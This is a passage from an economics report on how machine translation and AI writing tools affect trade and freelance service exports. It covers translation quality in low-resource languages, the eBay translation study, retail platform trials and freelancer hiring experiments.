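| Yoruba | 55.9 | 68.0 | 66.2 | 67.4 |
| Zulu | 63.2 | 66.2 | 68.8 | 68.7 |

Most freelancers will not have ten good sample translations to paste in, so the columns without samples are closer to ordinary use. In those columns, Hausa scores more than ten points higher when translated into English than out of it. A Hausa-speaking designer's proposal would therefore be translated fairly well and may impress the client, but the client's brief would be translated less well, and the designer may produce the wrong logo as a result. However, many people read English better than they write it, and they can use translation for their own messages while reading the brief in the original.

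The models are improving quickly. The older GPT-4o scored 39.4 from English into Amharic when given no samples. Longer texts remain difficult. The two best models averaged about 68 on single sentences but 48.3 on whole documents.

The main reason for the lag is a shortage of training text. *Omnilingual MT* (Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system built at Meta for 1,600 languages, notes that existing collections contain too much religious and formal writing and too little everyday language. Models can often translate out of a small language by using its similarity to other languages, but translating into it requires the right words and grammar. For example, when OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 120B translated into English, its chrF-type score fell from 65 for high-resource languages to 34 for low-resource ones. In the other direction, it fell from 64 to 26.

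Some languages may lack the specialist terms a translation needs. The translators for *AfriScience-MT* had to coin scientific terms, and some reported that technical papers took up to ten times as long to translate as general texts. Automatic training can also reduce quality. When Cohere used an AI judge to improve its model, quality fell in a few low-resource languages because the judge was weak in them.

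Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026), in *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss*, test translation without a judge who knows the languages being tested. They have a model translate an English text through other languages and back, then compare the two English versions. A score of 80 is the usual threshold for a usable translation. Leading open models scored above 88 on sequences of high-resource languages and below 50 on low-resource ones, where they invented some content and left some out. Errors build up over the steps, so a single translation into Hausa or Amharic should be better than the low scores suggest. A freelancer can run the same check on a message before sending it, but won't know which step caused a mistake.

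### Why the same message can cost more

Language models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and vendors usually charge by the token. Developers build the list of tokens from sequences that are common in the training text, much of which is English. A common English word is often one token, while an Amharic or Khmer word may break into several.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a message takes 200 tokens in English and 600 in Amharic, and the vendor charges $10 per million tokens. The English message costs 0.2 cents and the Amharic one 0.6 cents. That difference is too small to make anyone lose a $15 bookkeeping job, but it might matter to a company that handles millions of messages. Extra tokens also slow the reply and leave less room for long documents.

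Two things limit the penalty. Alastruey and colleagues enlarged their system's vocabulary to 256,000 tokens, partly to handle neglected scripts better. Skorobogat and colleagues found that models almost always do their intermediate reasoning in English, whatever the language of the question, so the cost of that reasoning should not rise much for other languages.

### Live speech

A common design for speech translation has three stages: one program turns speech into text, another translates the text, and a third reads the result aloud. If an unfamiliar accent leads the first program to hear "fifteen" as "fifty", the second will translate the wrong number perfectly. Delay is partly a matter of grammar. A Hindi sentence usually ends with its verb, which English needs much earlier, so the system has to wait or guess. (Accent conversion, which some call centers use, is a different product, for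 agents who already speak English.)

The WMT26 ratings cover recorded dialogue, which the systems could translate without time pressure. In *In the Blind*, translations of spoken passages by GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 80, while those by smaller open models averaged 53. Human translators scored 83, though on a partly different set of spoken passages. Annotators marked about three errors per spoken passage in the paper's mixed set, against 0.6 per passage of software text. A live call is harder to translate than recorded dialogue because the system must translate each statement before hearing later ones that might clarify it.

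Commercial products began with the large languages. Google offered English and Spanish first when it added speech translation to its Meet video calls in 2025, and Microsoft's interpreter for Teams started with nine languages, none of them African or South Asian. Alastruey and colleagues suggest combining their translator with Meta's speech recognizer for small languages to produce written translations of speech. That could help someone follow a recorded briefing in Amharic, but it would not be enough for them to work as a call center agent.

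### Teams that work through translation

Scores for single passages don't measure how well people work together through a translator, because people can ask questions and correct each other. In *Facilitating Global Team Meetings Between Language-Based Subgroups*, Zhang, Owusu and colleagues (2022) tested this with 80 participants from an American university, in 20 teams of four strangers. Each team had two native English speakers and two native Mandarin speakers.

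Each team had to choose the best of four candidates for a research job. Each member had a different part of the candidates' CVs, and the team could only see that Chen was the best by combining them. The pairs first discussed the candidates by text chat in their own language for 15 minutes. In half of the teams, each pair then spent ten minutes reading the other pair's chat. The English speakers read a machine translation, and the Mandarin speakers read the English original. Finally, all four team members met for 15 minutes in an English text chat.

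Four of the ten teams that exchanged chats chose Chen, and none of the other ten did. Members of the teams that exchanged chats rated the meeting as clearer (6.3 against 5.6 on a seven-point scale) and the other pair as more trustworthy. They also questioned each other more closely and gave evidence for their judgments more often, but did not report a heavier workload. The translation was far from perfect. English speakers rated the translated chats 4.5 out of 7 for ease of understanding, while Mandarin speakers rated the originals 5.9.

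The experiment is encouraging but small. Even if the exchange had no effect, a split of four to none between two groups of ten teams would occur about 9 percent of the time. The comparison teams also had neither the chats nor the ten minutes to read them, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of translation from the benefit of sharing information. But the software was only about as good as the strong systems of 2018, so the same exchange should work better today.

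Weber worried that machine translation would make people think they understood each other when they did not. The teams were overconfident, but the software was not the cause. Those that exchanged chats and still chose the wrong candidate rated their confidence at 5.9 out of 7, and the teams without translation, all of which chose wrong, were just as confident.

Zhang and colleagues report that earlier laboratory studies, which translated conversations as they happened, had mixed results. A single bad sentence can derail a live exchange, but someone reading a chat log can skip it and still get the gist. The software can also use the rest of the log to interpret an unclear sentence. For a contractor in São Paulo, translated notes before a meeting may therefore be more useful than live translation during it.

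### Which services can live with the errors

Moorkens, Way and Lankford (2024) suggest as a rule of thumb in *Sociotechnical Effects of Machine Translation* that the degree of automation should depend on the value of a text, the risk if it is wrong and how long people will use it. Machine translation is good enough for a social media post, but a hospital's instructions to patients need careful human checking. So does a three-word advertising slogan, because a dull translation would waste the money spent on it.

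By this rule, proposals and everyday messages on freelance platforms are good candidates for machine translation, at least in the large languages, because they are short-lived and either side can ask what the other meant. Programming is an even better candidate. Kocmi and colleagues found software text the easiest kind to translate, and a programmer who misreads a specification will often find out when the program fails a test. Customer support by email can work if a bilingual employee approves the standard answers in advance.

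Bookkeeping is riskier than it looks, because one misunderstood instruction about tax can cause errors in a hundred invoices, though a client can easily catch the mistake by checking the first five. Contracts and medical claims need a bilingual reviewer every time. Machine translation is least suited, for now, to telephone support in a language the agent doesn't speak, because there is no time to check the translation and the caller may already be angry.

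For risky work, paying someone to review the translations adds back part of the language cost that the software removed. A small exporter that needs machine translation is unlikely to employ anyone who can do this review, and the client probably doesn't either. Firms in Manila or Bengaluru already have many employees who know English, so they can check translations much more cheaply than a newcomer that has to hire a reviewer.

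## Language barriers and translation tools in goods trade

Quality ratings can't show whether a better translation leads to more sales. Economists have mostly studied that question using data on goods trade, because customs offices have long recorded who ships what to whom and online marketplaces began translating listings years before ChatGPT.

### A common language in the gravity equation

A simple version of the gravity model is

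ln *X* = *a* + *b* ln(*Y*₁*Y*₂) − *d* ln *D* + λ*L*

where *X* is the trade between the two countries, *Y*₁ and *Y*₂ are the sizes of their economies, *D* is the distance between them, and *L* is 1 if they share a language and 0 if they do not. Researchers estimate *a*, *b*, *d* and λ from the trade of many pairs of countries. Most add further terms for a shared border, a colonial past or a trade agreement.

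Because the equation is in logarithms, a common language multiplies trade by exp(λ), a gain of 100 × (exp(λ) − 1) percent. If λ is 0.5, exp(λ) is about 1.65, so two countries that would trade $100 million without a common language trade about $165 million with one. A small coefficient can be read directly as a percentage (0.05 is about 5 percent), but a large one needs the formula, since a coefficient of 1 means 172 percent more trade rather than 100 percent.

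Weber cites the same 65 percent estimate in his forecast for machine translation. It comes from Frankel, Stein and Wei (1995), who compared trade between countries that shared one of nine languages with trade between otherwise similar pairs that did not. Countries that share a language often belonged to the same empire, and colonial ties can increase trade in other ways, so Weber attributes half of the effect to those ties and the other half, about 32 percent, to language. If machine translation removed half of the language barrier, trade between two countries would rise by about 16 percent.

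Weber chose both halves as round numbers, without drawing on data, to show that the gain would be large even on cautious assumptions. Dividing the coefficient by four, which fits the equation better than dividing the percentage, gives a gain of 13 percent. Weber also cites Lohmann (2011), who scored how much two countries' languages differ, not just whether they are the same. A 10 percent higher score was associated with 7 to 10 percent less trade.

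The economists Jacques Melitz and Farid Toubal report larger effects on the economics website VoxEU. They separate the effect of a common official language from that of a common spoken language. Together the two have a coefficient of about 1, of which the official language accounts for 0.30 to 0.35. They attribute this part to translation, because public support for a language helps people who don't speak it to get messages in it. If they are right, a machine translator that did everything an official language does would raise trade between two countries by 35 to 42 percent, though they doubt that it would do so much.

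### What a common language brings besides translation

Spoken language accounts for the other two-thirds of the coefficient, and only part of that comes from the ability to talk. People who share a language often share ancestry, religion and tastes, and many prefer to deal with people like themselves. Melitz and Toubal find signs of this in trade in differentiated goods, which buyers choose from a particular supplier. For these goods, a common native language matters beyond the ability to converse, and a common religion matters more than it does for other goods. Within Europe, countries whose people differ more in height, hair color and head shape also trade less with each other. When Melitz and Toubal control for these differences, the effect of a common native language shrinks noticeably.

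A shared spoken language matters even for commodities traded on an exchange, where buyers and sellers have almost nothing to discuss. This is possibly because a buyer whose shipment arrives late or spoiled may have to go to court abroad, where it helps to know the seller's language.

Machine translation can't supply shared ancestry or a familiar legal system. A shop owner in Texas may trust a bookkeeper in Dakar less than one in Ohio, even if her emails are well written. But translation's contribution could exceed the one-third that Melitz and Toubal assign to it, since they were thinking mainly of translated documents and messages. Software that translates live conversation also provides some of the benefits of a shared spoken language.

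Much less is known about services. Files don't pass through customs as parcels do, so the figures on which country sells which service to which customer have many gaps. Wu and colleagues noted that the basic gravity pattern holds for services as well as goods, and a common language very probably helps there too. It may well help more, because a buyer of bookkeeping has to discuss their accounts, while a buyer of screws only needs to read a label. But a coefficient estimated on goods can't show how much more.

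### eBay changes its translator

All these estimates compare countries that differ in many ways besides language. A better test would lower the language barrier for some countries and not others. eBay did roughly this in 2014, and *Does Machine Translation Affect International Trade?* (Brynjolfsson, Hui and Liu, 2018) used the company's records to measure the result.

When a shopper in Mexico typed "celulares" into eBay's search box, the site translated the word into English, searched the American listings and showed their titles in Spanish. Bing Translator handled both translations until 2014, when eBay replaced it with its own statistical system, a type that predates neural translation. eBay trained the system on its own data and on text from the web, and added rules to keep numbers and brand names intact. The site's menus and product categories were already in Spanish and did not change.

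eBay compared the two systems by asking three language experts to accept or reject translations of the 500 most common search queries. At least two of them accepted 91.4 percent of the new system's translations, against 84.4 percent of Bing's. Bing translated "celulares" as "cellular", for example, while the new system produced "cell phones". MIT News' *When machine learning packs an economic punch* gives a similar gain for titles, from 82 to 90 percent. The share of rejected queries fell by almost half, from 15.6 to 8.6 percent, though the researchers call the upgrade moderate.

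eBay introduced the new query translation in Latin America in May 2014 and title translation in July. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared American sellers' exports to Spanish-speaking Latin America with their exports to other destinations, over the six months before and after May. The number of items sold rose by 17.5 percent more in Latin America, and revenue by 13.1 percent more. (The 17.5 percent is a coefficient of 0.175 read directly as a percentage. The exact formula gives 19 percent.) Revenue grew less because average prices fell slightly, possibly because more American sellers were now competing for the same buyers.

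The gain was about 5 percent in each of the first four months, too small to distinguish from chance. It rose to 15 percent in the fifth month and 28 percent by the twelfth. The researchers attribute the delay to sellers, who waited about three months before offering more of their goods abroad.

A general boom in Latin America could have produced the same pattern, so the researchers also compared eBay's sales there with total American exports to the same countries, nearly all of which bypass eBay. This gave an estimated revenue gain of 11.8 percent, close to the first result. They found no unusual rise in new buyers, which is some evidence that an advertising campaign didn't cause the gain, though the estimate is imprecise. With Portuguese-speaking Brazil as the only comparison, the gain in items sold was 20.3 percent over six months but 55.3 percent over twelve. The second figure is too large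 to attribute to machine translation and probably has more to do with Brazil's recession.

In July 2014 eBay also began using the system for British and Irish listings shown to shoppers in France, Italy and Spain. Exports from Britain and Ireland to these countries rose by 13.9 percent relative to their exports elsewhere. This comparison is imperfect because some of the other countries were in Latin America, where eBay had just introduced the new system for American listings.

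Russia had received the system first, in January 2014. Exports from English-speaking countries to Russia rose by 17.1 percent relative to those from other countries. But Russia annexed Crimea soon after the system arrived, and sanctions followed. When the researchers compared eBay's exports with offline exports instead, the gain fell to 5.8 percent and was no longer statistically significant. They do not trust their overall estimate for Russia, and it deserves little weight.

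### Which products gained most

If the translator caused the rise in sales, the gains should be largest where language had been the greatest obstacle. The estimates for Latin America fit this well:

| | Gain in number of items sold |
|---|---|
| Differentiated products, such as clothing and antiques | 18.7% |
| Standardized products, such as phones and books | 12.5% |
| Items under $10 | 19.3% |
| Items of $200 or more | 13.4% |
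| Less experienced buyers | 17.6% |
| Experienced buyers | 11.5% |

A model number identifies a phone in any language, but an antique or a dress needs a description. Each extra word in a listing's title added about 1.3 percentage points to the gain from translation. Price also matters because understanding a foreign listing takes about as much effort for a $5 item as for a $500 one, so the effort deters more buyers from the cheap item. Experienced buyers, defined as those who spent at least $2,500 on eBay in the previous year, may have needed translation less because they knew more English or already used other tools.

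Brynjolfsson and colleagues also mention "Specialty Services", along with coins and dolls, among the product categories with larger gains. eBay uses this category for jobs such as custom printing and design. This is a small piece of evidence that the result extends to services, although the sellers were in the United States.

### Why the published figure is 10.9 percent

*Does Machine Translation Affect International Trade?*, the version published in *Management Science* (2019), has a main estimate of 10.9 percent, down from 17.5 percent in the earlier version. It uses a different method, comparing listings with long and short titles within the countries that received the new system rather than comparing countries.

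Suppose that after title translation begins, Mexican purchases rise by 5.3 percent for listings with five-word titles and by 15.9 percent for listings with fifteen-word titles. The difference is 10.6 percentage points over ten words, or 1.06 points per word. If a stronger peso had raised all purchases by another 8 points, both increases would be larger but the difference would be the same. Comparing listings by title length within a country therefore removes the effect of anything that changes purchases of all listings equally, which a comparison between countries can't do.

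The purchases in this example are invented, but the 1.06 percent is the estimate MIT News reports. At that rate, a 10.9 percent gain corresponds to a title of just over ten words. The article's *Online Appendix* (2019) uses the same method to estimate 0.8 percent a word for France, Italy and Spain and 0.5 percent for Russia.

The appendix still includes the older estimate of 17.5 percent and explains much of why it differs from the newer 10.9 percent. The older estimate covers the translation of both search queries and listing titles. The newer one covers only titles, because better search in May should have helped listings with long and short titles about equally, so the two estimates are compatible. The lower estimate rests on better evidence, but it assumes that the gain is proportional to the number of words in the title, and so zero for an empty title. It would also be too high if shoppers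 moved from listings with short titles to listings with long ones.

Weber, who used the working paper, thought its estimate of 17 to 21 percent broadly supported his own estimate of 16 percent. The similarity is probably a coincidence, because the working paper's figure is for eBay replacing one translation tool with a better one, while Weber's is for removing half of the language barrier between two countries.

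### Translation as a cut in distance

The researchers also express their result as a reduction in distance. According to an earlier study of eBay by Lendle and colleagues (2016), a 10 percent cut in the distance between two countries raises their trade on the site by 3.51 percent, or 0.351 percent for each 1 percent cut. The 13.1 percent rise in revenue in the working paper is therefore equivalent to a 37.3 percent cut in distance (13.1 / 0.351). On this basis, *How Machine Learning Can Break Down Language and Trade Barriers* (Relihan 2018) states that better translation had the same effect on trade as making the world 37 percent smaller.

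The figure in the published article is 26 percent. MIT News presents it alongside the 10.9 percent, but dividing 10.9 by 0.351 gives 31. The 26 percent appears to come from revenue, which rose by 0.89 percent for each word in the title, according to the *Online Appendix*. That is about 9.2 percent for a title of just over ten words, and dividing 9.2 by 0.351 gives 26.

Both figures sound impressive partly because distance matters so little on eBay. Gravity studies of ordinary goods usually find that trade falls roughly in proportion to distance, so cutting distance by about 8 percent would produce the same gain in revenue for those goods.

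An eBay seller who wants to export has to figure out customs and shipping for each destination, as a World Bank blog post explains, and eBay set up its Global Shipping Program to make this easier. Hui estimates that removing this burden raised export revenue by 12.3 percent in 2013. In their working paper, Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that better translation raised export revenue by about as much, 13.1 percent.

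### New trade or diverted trade

Melitz and Toubal wrote their column partly in reply to Richard Baldwin, who had used the eBay study to argue that machine translation would greatly increase world trade. They object that nobody knows where the extra sales came from. American eBay sellers sold more to Latin America, but other American firms may have sold less there, or American exports to the rest of the world may have fallen.

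The eBay data can't rule out the first possibility. eBay carried only about 1.4 percent of American exports in the kinds of products it sells. If its share in Latin America was similar, and every extra dollar exported through eBay replaced a dollar of exports by American firms outside eBay, those firms' exports fell by less than 0.2 percent, which is too little to notice in the trade figures.

Diversion from other countries is most likely for one-of-a-kind items, since a seller who ships an antique doll to Lima can't also ship it to Toronto. In an invented example, American sellers ship 100,000 items to Latin America and 2 million elsewhere, and all 17,500 extra items sent to Latin America would otherwise have gone to other countries. Exports to those countries then fall by 0.9 percent, so the study overstates the gain in Latin America by only about one percentage point, yet the sellers'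 total exports have not grown. Diversion would therefore bias the eBay estimate only slightly, but it would make the estimate a poor guide to the effect on world trade. Complete diversion is unlikely, though, because exports of standardized products also rose 12.5 percent, and a seller who has shipped one new phone can usually get another.

The other half of the critique is about gravity models. Most modern studies give each country a fixed effect, a constant that absorbs everything that influences its trade with all partners alike, including how much it trades in total. The language coefficient then measures only how a country divides its trade among its partners. Melitz and Toubal compare this to a new bakery opening closer to home. A household may buy all its bread there without eating any more of it.

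When Melitz (2008) measured trade between two countries relative to their trade with everyone, the coefficient on a common language fell from 0.95 to 0.81. Melitz and Toubal conclude that a common language may reduce total foreign trade, though they admit this is counterintuitive and needs confirmation. They suggest that better translation could also increase domestic trade. In Switzerland, for example, German speakers might buy more from French-speaking compatriots and less from Germany. The same could happen in India, where people speak many more languages.

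They are right about what gravity models measure, and the point applies to Weber's 16 percent as well as to the 65 percent it is based on. A single country such as Senegal gains when buyers choose it over other partners, but lower-income countries as a group gain nothing by winning clients from one another. The bakery comparison may be too pessimistic for services, because firms still do much of their office work themselves or buy it locally. Translation could move some of that work abroad, though neither the gravity estimates nor the eBay study shows how much.

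### Seven trials at an online retailer

eBay gave the new translator to whole countries at once. A large cross-border retail platform later went further and assigned AI tools to individual shoppers at random. Fang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI and Sales Productivity*, report on seven such trials from September 2023 to June 2024. The platform connects hundreds of thousands of mostly small sellers with buyers in more than 100 countries and works in about 20 languages. It also sells products of its own, which come mainly from Chinese suppliers.

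| Use of generative AI | Comparison | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot for questions before a purchase | Message that no service was available | Sales up 16.3% |
| Translating and refining search queries | Basic translation | Sales up 2.9% |
| Writing product descriptions | Existing descriptions, if any | Sales up 2.1% |
| Writing marketing messages | Messages written by staff | No clear effect on sales |
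| Rewriting titles for Google ads | Sellers' own titles | No clear effect on sales |
| Contesting customers' payment disputes | Sellers and outsourced workers | Success rate up 15% |
| Translating live chats with agents | The same service without translation | Customer satisfaction up 5.2% |

Six of the trials randomized shoppers, and the one on Google ads randomized products. For payment disputes and live chats, Fang and colleagues had only the platform's estimates, with no sales data or margins of error. One author worked for the platform and two others were consultants to it. The platform's managers also picked the uses they considered most promising, so the results do not represent retail work in general.

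The search trial is the cleanest test of translation. It covered 1.8 million shoppers who searched in Arabic, Japanese or Polish, languages the old system had handled poorly. The platform matches searches to products in English. The old system translated the words of a query, while the new one was designed to infer what the shopper wanted and write a clearer query in English. Shoppers with the new system looked at fewer products before buying and spent 2.9 percent more, though the plausible range for the increase in spending runs from almost zero to about 6 percent. As on eBay, the gains were larger for people who had bought little before.

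The 2.9 percent gain is not directly comparable with eBay's 17.5 percent, because the trial lasted only nine days in each language and did not change the translation of titles. Only a small fraction of the platform's customers received the new system, so sellers had no reason to respond. eBay's gain was only about 5 percent in the first months, before sellers began to offer more goods abroad, so short trials probably miss much of translation's effect on trade.

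The trial of product descriptions ran in English, Spanish, French, Portuguese and Korean. Much of the gain seems to have come from having any text, rather than from translation. Nearly half of the platform's own products had little or no written description, because their Chinese suppliers usually put the information in pictures. Among English-speaking shoppers, sales rose by 6.5 percent for products that had started with fewer than 50 words and did not change for the others.

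### A chatbot and a translator for Filipino agents

The chatbot had the largest effect because shoppers without it got no help before buying. The platform reserved its human agents for problems after a purchase, so shoppers in the comparison group who asked a question beforehand were told only that nobody was available. The chatbot answered such questions in any language at any hour.

In another test, Fang and colleagues compared the chatbot with human agents. Shoppers who had the chatbot spent 3.7 percent more, but the difference could easily be due to chance, since the margin of error runs from about 6 percent less to 14 percent more. When the chatbot handed unresolved questions to a person, sales were 11.5 percent higher than with human agents alone, though this result is only marginally significant. Based on these results, a retailer might keep some agents for difficult cases but would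 not need them for every question.

The live chat trial involved an actual service export from a lower-income country. The platform employs English-speaking customer service agents in the Philippines because native speakers of each market's language cost roughly three times as much. In October 2023, about 200,000 customers who did not speak English contacted the service. Some received the usual help in English. For the others, generative AI translated in both directions, so a Korean customer could read and write in Korean while the agent worked in English.

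Customer satisfaction rose by 5.2 percent, according to the platform's data team. If this figure is accurate, translation improved a service that the Philippines already sold. It could also help the country win new work, since the platform would have less reason to pay for native speakers elsewhere. The trial did not measure whether the platform hired more agents in the Philippines or fewer elsewhere. Satisfaction is also a weak measure of success, because a customer may be pleased with an answer in Korean before finding out that it is wrong.

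That same month, the platform was testing the chatbot that answered shoppers without an agent. The other tool required a worker in the Philippines, but both let the platform serve people in their own language without hiring someone who spoke it. One was used before purchases, and the other mostly for disputes and questions about promotions.

### From parcels to services

The eBay study measured exports from the United States to mostly poorer countries, and the sellers did not have to write in Spanish. Service exporters in lower-income countries need help in the opposite direction, where the seller knows little English and the buyer knows only English. The retail platform is closer to their situation because many of its goods come from China, but there too the tools mostly helped shoppers find and understand products.

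A buyer of goods needs language mainly before the sale. Once a shopper in Mexico has found the right coat, the seller can ship it without another message. Photographs also make up for a badly translated listing title, and the shopper can return a coat that doesn't fit. A client who hires a designer has to explain the brief, comment on drafts and ask for changes, and any of these messages can be misunderstood. Mistakes in services can also be harder to correct, as when an accountant gets a year of accounts wrong.

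Translation may also increase trade in goods with fewer other changes than trade in services would need. Brynjolfsson warned in MIT News against generalizing from eBay, where translation could raise sales without much else changing. A bank that wants to hire a French-speaking software team in Dakar would have to change how it writes specifications, runs meetings and checks work. Gains in services should therefore come more slowly than on eBay, and some firms will not make these changes.

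The pattern of gains on eBay is more encouraging, because translation helped most with cheap, varied products that needed many words to describe, and small freelance jobs share these features. In the invented bookkeeping example, language added $35 to a job for which the bookkeeper charged $15, so reducing that cost could easily determine whether she got the work. Hiring a few interpreters would add relatively little to the cost of a software contract worth millions.

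Like eBay, freelance platforms also handle payments, publish ratings and settle disputes. This should reduce the worry about foreign courts that may explain part of the effect of a common spoken language. A firm that sells directly to foreign clients lacks this protection, so the eBay results are a better guide to small jobs on a platform than to call center or software contracts.

Goods and services also differ in supply. A phone seller can order more stock when foreign demand rises, but a bookkeeper can work only so many hours. Once her week is full, further demand can only raise her price or bring in new bookkeepers.

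The eBay estimates also do not account for automation. Better translation helped Americans sell coats to Mexico, but software could not make the coats. The gain on eBay therefore shows how sales can respond when only the language barrier falls, whereas in many services AI can also do part of the work.

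## Writing tools and non-native English speakers on freelance platforms

Freelancers rely more on writing to win work than eBay sellers, who can show buyers photographs of their goods. A freelancer writes a profile, which serves as her résumé, and sends a short proposal to each client she wants to work for. If her English is weak, clients may pass her over for jobs she could do well. AI writing tools can correct her English or write the whole proposal, but her competitors can use them too.

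### Platforms divided by language

The Oxford Internet Institute launched the Online Labour Index in 2016 to count the projects that clients post on freelance platforms. At first it covered only five English-language platforms, including Upwork, Fiverr and Freelancer.com. *Online Labour Index 2020* (Stephany, Kässi and colleagues, 2021) added three platforms in Spanish and three in Russian, because language barriers and clients' preference for hiring at home had created separate regional markets. By 2021, more than half of the freelancers in the index lived in India, Pakistan and Bangladesh, countries with strong English and technical skills. In the four years to 2021, before ChatGPT was released, India's share rose from 25 to 33 percent.

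*The Role of Local Online Gig Platforms*, a World Bank note by Rodriguez Tapia and Iacob (2024), counts 545 platforms for online work. Local platforms, which serve a single country or region, make up 73 percent of the total but attract only 29 percent of the web traffic. The largest in Latin America is Workana, which operates in Spanish and Portuguese. The World Bank describes it as a response to talented workers being excluded by language, and its freelancers rank English among the least important skills for success.

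Local platforms only partly replace the English-language market. They often pay less because most of their clients are small firms in the region. A Colombian designer who works for a Colombian shop is also not exporting. Only about 6 percent of local platforms focus on sub-Saharan Africa, so a Hausa speaker may not find one.

Many freelancers on global platforms are not fully comfortable in English. In a World Bank survey of online workers, 57 percent chose to answer in another language, and even among those on global platforms, only half answered in English. These freelancers have already managed to register and get paid, so writing tools should help them sooner than people who have yet to join.

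The language of a market also affects what people charge. *Language segmentation of the online sports labor market* (Dagaev, Parshakov and Usanin, 2026) studied 1,314 chess coaches, whose official ratings measure their playing strength. Among coaches with similar ratings from countries with similar incomes, lessons in English cost about 5 percent more, and lessons in Spanish about 20 percent less, than lessons in languages such as French, Hindi and Turkish. However, this mostly compares different coaches, and those who offered lessons in a foreign language did not charge more than those who didn't. A Spanish-speaking coach who starts advertising in English may therefore find more pupils without being able to raise her price.

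### A trial of writing help for newcomers

The best evidence that writing help gets freelancers hired comes from a randomized trial run before ChatGPT. Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton (2023), in *Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers’ Resumes Increases Hires*, studied 480,948 people who registered on a large freelance platform between June 8 and July 14, 2021. A random half had a tool that underlined mistakes and suggested better spelling, grammar and wording as they wrote their profiles. The tool was not generative, so it could not write the profiles for them.

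Many people never finish registering, so the main results cover the 194,700 who wrote something in their profiles and had them approved by the platform. Just over 80 percent of them came from outside the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. Profiles written with the tool had 5 percent fewer errors.

Within 28 days, clients hired 3.09 percent of the newcomers without the tool and 3.34 percent of those with it. That is an 8 percent increase, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 percent. The absolute effect is small, with two or three more newcomers finding a first job for every 1,000 who had the tool. Newcomers with the tool did not apply for more jobs or ask for higher pay, so the difference must come from the clients' choices.

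Freelancers hired by the hour earned $19.01 an hour with the tool and $17.25 without it, a difference of about 10 percent. This is probably because clients hired more of the freelancers who charged higher rates, not because the tool raised anyone's rate. Clients nearly always pay what the freelancer asks, and both groups asked for about the same rates.

The tool corrected more errors for people outside the four English-speaking countries, but it did not close the gap in hiring. Their likelihood of finding work rose by 8.4 percent, compared with 7.35 percent for newcomers from the four countries, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Without the tool, newcomers from the four countries were about twice as likely to find work, so a similar percentage gain raised their hiring rate by more percentage points. The comparison is a rough test of language because it groups people by country,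 so an Indian graduate who has studied in English all her life counts as a non-native speaker.

The trial also cannot show whether the extra hires increased the total number of jobs, because a client who picks a newcomer with a better profile usually turns down someone else. Wiles and colleagues expect such losses to be small, and would worry less about them if they fell on established freelancers, who find it easier to get work. According to the journal version of *Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers’ Resumes Increases Hires*, Horton and Wiles received funding from the platform and had both consulted for it. None of the researchers received money from the company that made the tool.

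### Clarity or a false signal

Better writing could help freelancers win jobs in two ways. On the clarity view, a well-written profile makes it easier for clients to see what a freelancer can do. On the signaling view, good writing is evidence of care and ability. If so, a tool that gives everyone good writing destroys this evidence, and clients hire people who turn out to be worse than they seemed.

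Wiles and colleagues tested whether the tool misled clients by looking at the ratings that clients give after a job and that freelancers never see. If clients had been misled, those ratings should have fallen. The average was 8.56 out of 10 for freelancers with the tool and 8.63 for those without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Clients were also equally likely to rehire freelancers from either group. The researchers take these results as support for the clarity view.

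The test is weaker than it looks because only about one in fourteen of the people hired with the tool owed the job to it, so even poor work by these extra hires would barely change the average. Taken at face value, the two averages imply that the extra hires had a rating of about 7.6, a point below everyone else, but the margin of error is more than two points either way. Wiles and colleagues estimate a less than 10 percent chance that the extra hires were worse by 2.4 points, or one standard deviation. The trial makes it unlikely that clients were badly misled, but they could still have been mildly disappointed. It also provides little evidence about jobs in which writing is the product, because too few writers found work.

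The tool corrected what people had already written about themselves. A model such as ChatGPT can write a whole proposal and make a designer who has barely read the job post look keen and well prepared. The clarity view is therefore more convincing for corrected profiles than for proposals that AI writes from scratch.

### Non-native speakers after ChatGPT

Jingman Cao and Zhonglin Li of the National University of Singapore studied ChatGPT's effect on Upwork in a 2025 working paper, *AI for Fairness?*. They used data from January 2022 to October 2023, 11 months on each side of ChatGPT's release, and compared the change for non-native English speakers with the change for native speakers. Wong (2025) summarizes their results for the university in *Levelling the playing field*.

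Work was declining for freelancers in general, and non-native speakers lost less of it. Relative to native speakers, they gained 1.5 percent in the number of jobs, 4 percent in earnings per job and 5.5 percent in total earnings. Cao and Li then ran a placebo test, moving everything back a year as if ChatGPT had come out in November 2021:

| Relative gain of non-native speakers | Real release date | False date, a year earlier | Difference |
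|---|---|---|---|
| Number of jobs | 1.5% | 1.3% | 0.2 points |
| Earnings per job | 4.0% | 2.2% | 1.8 points |
| Total earnings | 5.5% | 3.2% | 2.3 points |

The gains at the false date were statistically significant, so non-native speakers were already catching up. If they had kept catching up at the same pace, ChatGPT would account for less than half of the gain in total earnings and almost none of the gain in jobs. For a freelancer who would otherwise earn $1,000 a month, the full estimated gain is $55, of which $23 remains after subtracting the earlier trend.

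The subtraction is only a rough guide. The months after the false date are nearly the same as the months before the real one. If non-native speakers were catching up steadily, both estimates contain the trend and the subtraction is right. If they made a single jump at the end of 2021, it affects only the placebo estimate, and the subtraction may understate ChatGPT's effect. The difference also has a wider margin of error than either estimate. Wong concludes that ChatGPT was a "powerful accelerator", but Cao and Li's warning that they may have overstated its effect seems closer to the truth.

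The comparison also assumes that ChatGPT had no effect on native speakers because they already wrote fluent English, but ChatGPT could also have reduced demand for their work. If native speakers did more of the writing jobs that AI can do, the gap would have narrowed even if no non-native speaker had used ChatGPT.

Jobs that move from one group to the other also count twice in the estimate. Suppose native and non-native speakers each have 100 jobs, and one job moves from a native to a non-native speaker. Native speakers lose 1 percent of their jobs and non-native speakers gain 1 percent, so the relative gain is 2 percent. The job is still a real export for a lower-income country that wins it, but the gain is half of what the estimate suggests.

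More importantly for exports, non-native speakers who were fluent in English formed significantly more connections with clients in high-income countries, such as the United States and Australia, after ChatGPT came out. Non-native speakers also won contracts with larger budgets and longer completion times. Better messages may have given clients the confidence to hire them for bigger jobs, although the shift may also have begun before ChatGPT. The results were clearest in technical fields such as engineering. Feedback was mixed in administrative support and customer service, which are closer to the work of call centers and back offices.

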